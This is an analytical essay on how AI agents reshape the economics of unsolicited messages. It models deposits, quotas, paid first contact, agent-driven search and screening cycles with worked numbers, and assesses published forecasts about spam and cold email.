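An advertiser with g = $0.50, f = 5% and c = $0.005 earns an average of 2.5 cents per message and spends half a cent to send it. If it loses 95% of its deposits, a 5-cent deposit adds an average of 4.75 cents to the cost of each message, and the advertiser stops sending.

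A fraudster who makes $50 from each reading is much harder to stop. Each message earns the fraudster $2.50 on average, so the deposit has to be above about $2.63 to deter them. Suppose a stranger with something useful to say expects to gain 45 cents per message, but loses one deposit in five because recipients' agents sometimes misjudge the message. A $2.63 deposit costs that stranger an average of 53 cents per message, so the stranger stops sending messages too.

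| Sender | Average gain per message | Deposits lost | Stops when the deposit exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | 2.5 cents | 95% | 2.1 cents |
| Stranger with a wanted message | 45 cents | 20% | $2.22 |
| Fraudster | $2.50 | 95% | $2.63 |

A wide range of deposits would stop the advertiser and let the stranger through, but no deposit does this for the fraudster. With a better filter that passes only 0.5% of frauds, a deposit of 26 cents is enough to stop the fraudster and still lets the stranger through, though the stranger loses about 5 cents per message.

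The 95% depends on who can claim the deposits. With an attention bond, recipients can take a deposit only after opening the message. If they open 5% of the advertiser's messages, it can't lose more than 5% of its deposits, so it will keep writing until the deposit exceeds 40 cents. The fraudster will keep writing until the deposit exceeds $49.90. Small deposits therefore work only if gatekeeping agents can claim the deposits on messages they discard, so honest strangers will sometimes lose money on messages that no person saw.

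The 5% chance of being read must also stay the same when other senders leave, as it does if the recipient's agent applies a fixed standard. If the agent instead fills twenty places every day, each departure improves the odds for the remaining senders. The number of messages is then gB/(c + φd), where B is the reading budget. This is why it took a 50-cent deposit to stop the paying spammers in the earlier example. A much smaller deposit is enough if the agent is willing to show its owner nothing when no message meets its standard.

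### A few providers filter an open channel

Email already works this way, and nobody has to agree to anything for it to continue. A user who leaves for a small provider probably gets a worse filter, and an advertiser who stops sending email leaves more room for rivals. The filter only has to keep the inbox bearable, even if spam remains profitable.

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice that could strengthen the providers further. People can take their own agent from one service to another, or they can borrow a platform's "bowling-shoe" agent. The borrowed agent is easier to set up and has access to the platform's data and tools, but it may steer its user towards what suits the platform. A platform can also slow down or shut out agents from elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues think some agents will be free because advertising pays for them, as it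 does for web search.

The losers are mostly the newcomers and private mail server owners who already struggle with the large providers' rules. Marketers would also lose something. Salesforce's *How to Win the Battle for Attention in the Agentic Email Inbox* calls the inbox "an AI-curated feed" whose readers may not need to open messages. Salesforce sells marketing software and benefits if marketers think their old methods have stopped working, but its claim is plausible. MarTech's *Email marketing is becoming an agent-to-agent system* likewise advises marketers to count completed actions, such as scheduled meetings, because opens and clicks mean less once agents read messages first.

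If marketers stop reporting open rates, that will show that agents are reading the mail, but not whose agents they are. If Google or Apple restricts outside agents' access to mail, that would be a clearer sign that the providers are taking over.

### People hear only from acquaintances

Rosedale, in *Ultraviolet Catastrophe*, expects people to abandon email and other open services where messages cost little to send. Two people who want to keep in contact would touch their phones together to create an encrypted channel, and strangers would have no address to write to. Many people already do something close to this with telephone calls by not answering numbers they don't recognise.

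Screening costs alone probably won't lead many people to shut out strangers. Suppose Alice's agent screens 2,000 messages a day on Anthropic's mid-sized model for $5. It shows her twenty, each taking 10 cents' worth of her time to read, and she wants seven of them. Strangers' mail then costs her $7 a day, so she should shut it out only if a good message is worth less than $1 to her on average. That threshold would fall to about 32 cents if the small model did the job equally well. With ten times as much mail and the same seven good messages, it would rise to about $7.40 on the mid-sized model. Many people would still pay that to hear from a real customer or an old friend.

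The bigger danger is that honest strangers stop writing before outreach agents do. A person who spends five minutes on a message uses $2 worth of time at the wage assumed earlier. If the message has a 5% chance of being read, writing it is worthwhile only if being read is worth more than $40 to that person. An outreach agent that spends half a cent per message needs only 10 cents. As people drop out, the average message gets worse and recipients have more reason to close their inboxes. Once most have closed them, anyone who reopens alone hears mainly from outreach agents. Open and closed inboxes could thus both be equilibria with the same technology, depending on where people start.

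People without connections lose the most, and introductions are a poor substitute for writing directly. When agents sorted their mail into folders in the simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, forwarded requests led to only 4% to 10% of the possible matches, less than half as many as direct requests did. Intermediaries also have limited attention, so a well-connected person who becomes everyone's route to a famous investor will soon get more requests than they can handle, just as the investor does.

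One sign to watch for is people taking down their published email addresses. Another is strangers asking mutual contacts for introductions to people they would once have emailed.

### Strangers pay for first contact

Telegram is the nearest working example of a service that lets users charge strangers to message them. According to Telegram, users must buy a Premium subscription before they can charge. Its developer documentation also provides for a commission, deducted from what the recipient receives. Telegram therefore has a financial interest in paid messages.

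A price like this can be stable for anyone who gets too much mail. A famous investor who stops charging while others continue gets flooded, and a stranger who refuses to pay doesn't get through. Someone who hears from two strangers a month has little to gain from charging and might deter both. Prices are therefore likely to spread only among people in demand, unless providers turn them on for everybody.

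Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back costs that AI has removed, for example by charging people for each social media post. They point to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites and now lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. They call the reasoning "Pigouvian", after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing people for the harm they do to others. The comparison doesn't fit messages perfectly, because the harm depends on whether the recipient wanted to hear from the sender.

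Senders with little money lose, as do those whose message mostly helps the recipient. How many of them lose depends on how much of the money recipients refund. The price works as a deposit if recipients return most of the money to strangers with something useful to say, but recipients who keep nearly all of it are selling access. Telegram already totals each sender's unrefunded payments to a user, so it could publish the refund rate.

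### Identified senders get quotas

arXiv now has to choose a number for its quota, which replaces a limit that used to exist without anybody setting it. Boboris writes that before AI there was a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, and arXiv's moderators stepped in only when somebody was well above it.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, is closer to email than a paper archive is. According to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies*, Meta planned in 2025 to test a monthly limit on messages that go unanswered. Three messages to someone the sender met at a conference would all count unless that person replied. If Q is the number of unanswered messages allowed and r is the share that get replies, a sender can send about

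Q/(1 − r)

Meta did not reveal the limit, but suppose it is 30 unanswered messages a month. Someone who gets replies to 90% of their messages can send 300 a month. An outreach agent with the 0.40% reply rate that the sales firm Belkins measured for cold email can send 30. The rule separates the two without anyone judging what they wrote. An accomplice who replies to everything doesn't help much, because an answered message doesn't count toward the limit but doesn't raise it either. But any reply takes a message out of the count, so a sender might provoke people into answering.

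The weak point is still that a sender can get many identities. Shahidi and colleagues note that proof of personhood, such as the World Foundation's iris scans, needs mass adoption to make a large difference.

Evading a quota also becomes more profitable the better the quota works. In the congestion model, an extra message that costs half a cent to send earns its sender nothing after costs when 2,000 messages arrive, but 4.5 cents if quotas cut the number to 200. Outreach firms would therefore pay more to rent somebody else's allowance. The price of renting an account would be a good sign of whether quotas are working. A high price would mean that senders can't easily get around them, and a price near zero would mean that they can, or that they don't need to.

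People with good reason to write to many strangers lose under a quota, and so do those who can't safely identify themselves.

### Recipients' agents search for what they want

Alice's agent could ignore all pitches and look for a web designer when she needs one. Shahidi and colleagues argue for this kind of market. Their title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using markets, such as learning prices and negotiating terms, explain much about how firms and industries are organised. An agent makes many of these tasks easy. It can read every review, ask dozens of firms for quotes at once and keep going after a person would have given up. Sellers would then learn more about what buyers want, and have more reason to improve their products than their advertising.

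Agents could also make better matching methods practical, such as deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each person on one side of a market proposes to their first choice. Everyone on the other side holds on to their best proposal and rejects the rest. Those who were rejected propose to their next choice, and this repeats until the rejections stop. Suppose Alice and a gallery both want to hire a designer called Bo, with Cy as their second choice, and Bo would rather work for the gallery. Bo turns Alice down and she gets Cy. Alice still prefers Bo, but Bo prefers the gallery, so no pair would both rather be matched with each other than keep the matches they have. The method requires people to rank their options, which is tedious with a thousand of them. An agent that knew its owner's tastes could do the ranking, and a computer could run all the proposals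 without anyone reading a pitch.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that an agent may not know its owner well enough to represent them accurately. They describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population on people's behalf but represent them with small errors. When enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the clones. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether congestion among searching agents could cancel out the gains from easier search even in simple cases, but leave the question open.

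An example with invented numbers suggests that congestion cancels the gains when an inquiry needs a human answer. Suppose designers are worth anywhere from nothing to $100 to a particular client, with every value equally likely, and the client can learn which is best only by asking for quotes. The best of five is worth $83 on average and the best of fifty $98, so asking fifty gains the client about $15. If each quote takes $2 worth of a designer's time, designers as a group spend $100 per job instead of $10, and the extra $90 is six times what the client gains. If designers' agents can prepare quotes for five cents each, fifty quotes cost $2.50, and both the client and the designers can be better off. Employers already face congestion of this kind. Shahidi and colleagues cite AI-written job applications, which take so little effort that they flood employers and make good candidates harder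 to pick.

Hadfield and Koh distinguish search on a platform, which can compare everyone's details with almost no effort, from search in the unstructured world outside. Outside a platform, an agent that asks fifty designers for quotes is contacting each one for the first time, so the designers need their own agents to screen messages. Finding the right people doesn't guarantee their attention. In the simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, even a perfect matching service was useless under heavy spam if recipients read messages in order of arrival.

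The nearest precedents are sites such as Upwork, which matches freelancers with clients, and Airbnb. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on early in markets like these. Their paper discloses that one of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, but states that the views are the authors' own. Still, they recall that many economists expected the internet to make sellers' prices converge, which largely didn't happen, and they warn that firms may respond to capable agents by making prices harder to compare.

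Search also can't find what nobody knows to look for. Alice would never have asked her agent to find the theatregoer who noticed that her booking page charges people twice. New businesses with unfamiliar products are hard to find for the same reason. Signs that search is replacing pitches would include websites that publish prices and request limits in a form that agents can read, and firms that get more of their business from buyers' agents while sending fewer pitches.

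### Mixtures and cycles

Alice could let acquaintances through free, ask uncertain strangers for a deposit and have her provider filter out obvious fraud. The earlier example of a 26-cent deposit shows why this may work better than any single method, since the deposit deters advertisers who are unwilling to pay it and the filter stops fraudsters who can afford it. LinkedIn already combines several methods in InMail, its paid messages to strangers. It takes a sender's credit if nobody replies, and it also collects recipients' ratings and limits senders whose average falls too low, according to Salesforce's *6 rules for more engaging linkedin inmails*. Recipients can also list the kinds of message they want.

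Recipients can adopt such a mixture before everyone else does, because the benefit for direct messages grew steadily with adoption in the simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues.

The contest may also never settle. Suppose careful screening costs one cent per message and lets through 0.5% of unwanted mail. Recipients who don't screen read everything, and each unwanted message wastes 10 cents of their time, so screening is worthwhile only if more than about 10% of their mail is unwanted. If everybody screens, the half-cent advertiser loses money and leaves, because it needs at least a 1% chance of being read. Recipients then have no reason to keep paying for screening, so they stop, and the advertiser returns.

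The contest is in balance when about one recipient in 200 doesn't screen, so the advertiser just breaks even, and a tenth of all mail is unwanted, so recipients do equally well whether or not they screen. But people who react to last month's mail will keep overshooting this balance, much as the spammer and filter did in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 simulation. Cheaper screening would make the swings matter less. At a hundredth of a cent per message, and with the same accuracy, screening would be worth paying for until unwanted mail fell to 0.1% of the total.

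There is no good evidence on whether real agents would reach an equilibrium. Sreedhar and colleagues kept every inbox rule fixed during their simulations, and they list agents that adapt their rules as future work.

### Forecasts

On 11 February 2026, Nikita Bier, the head of product at the social network X, predicted that spam and automation would make iMessage, phone calls and Gmail unusable in less than 90 days. He added, "And we will have no way to stop it." X runs its own messaging service, which would benefit if people lost faith in the others. The deadline passed on 12 May, and people still use all three channels. Shortly before the deadline, fezubia (2026) wrote in *AI-Generated Communication Is Breaking a System Built for Humans* that the direction of the claim was harder to dismiss than the date. That's reasonable, but Bier got the date wrong because he didn't account for countermeasures.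 More messages make a channel unusable only if recipients and providers don't respond, and they had been responding for thirty years.

The entrepreneur Greg Isenberg has forecast that cold email will die. For that to happen, f·g would have to fall below c + φ·d for nearly every sender, and without deposits it is still far above that threshold. If a reply is worth $10, an outreach agent that spends half a cent per message breaks even at a reply rate of 0.05%, an eighth of the rate that Belkins measured in late 2025. A person who spends $2 on each message needs replies to one in five, so handwritten cold email could well die long before automated cold email does.

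Instantly, which sells tools for sending cold email, predicts that the practice will survive. Its *Future of Cold Email* argues that high volume now works only with equally high personalisation and clean address lists, and that a human sales team can't manage all of this without AI. This forecast implies that people will need Instantly's product. It may still be right about individual firms, since a sender who targets better than its rivals gets more replies. But if all senders use the same tools, they lose that advantage while still sending more messages.

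In *The 6 Messages That Actually Matter*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) predicts that in five years nobody will open Gmail five times a day. Software would handle most of the 121 emails that he says an average office worker receives daily, and show only the six that matter. That software could be a provider's filter or an agent that people bring themselves. The post links to his venture firm's writing on the technology that would make this work, so he isn't a neutral observer. In an earlier post, Tunguz (2026) reported that he had begun to get emails addressed to "Tomasz or Tomasz's agent", though he attributed this to having written so much about AI. Neither post explains how a stranger's message would become one of the six.
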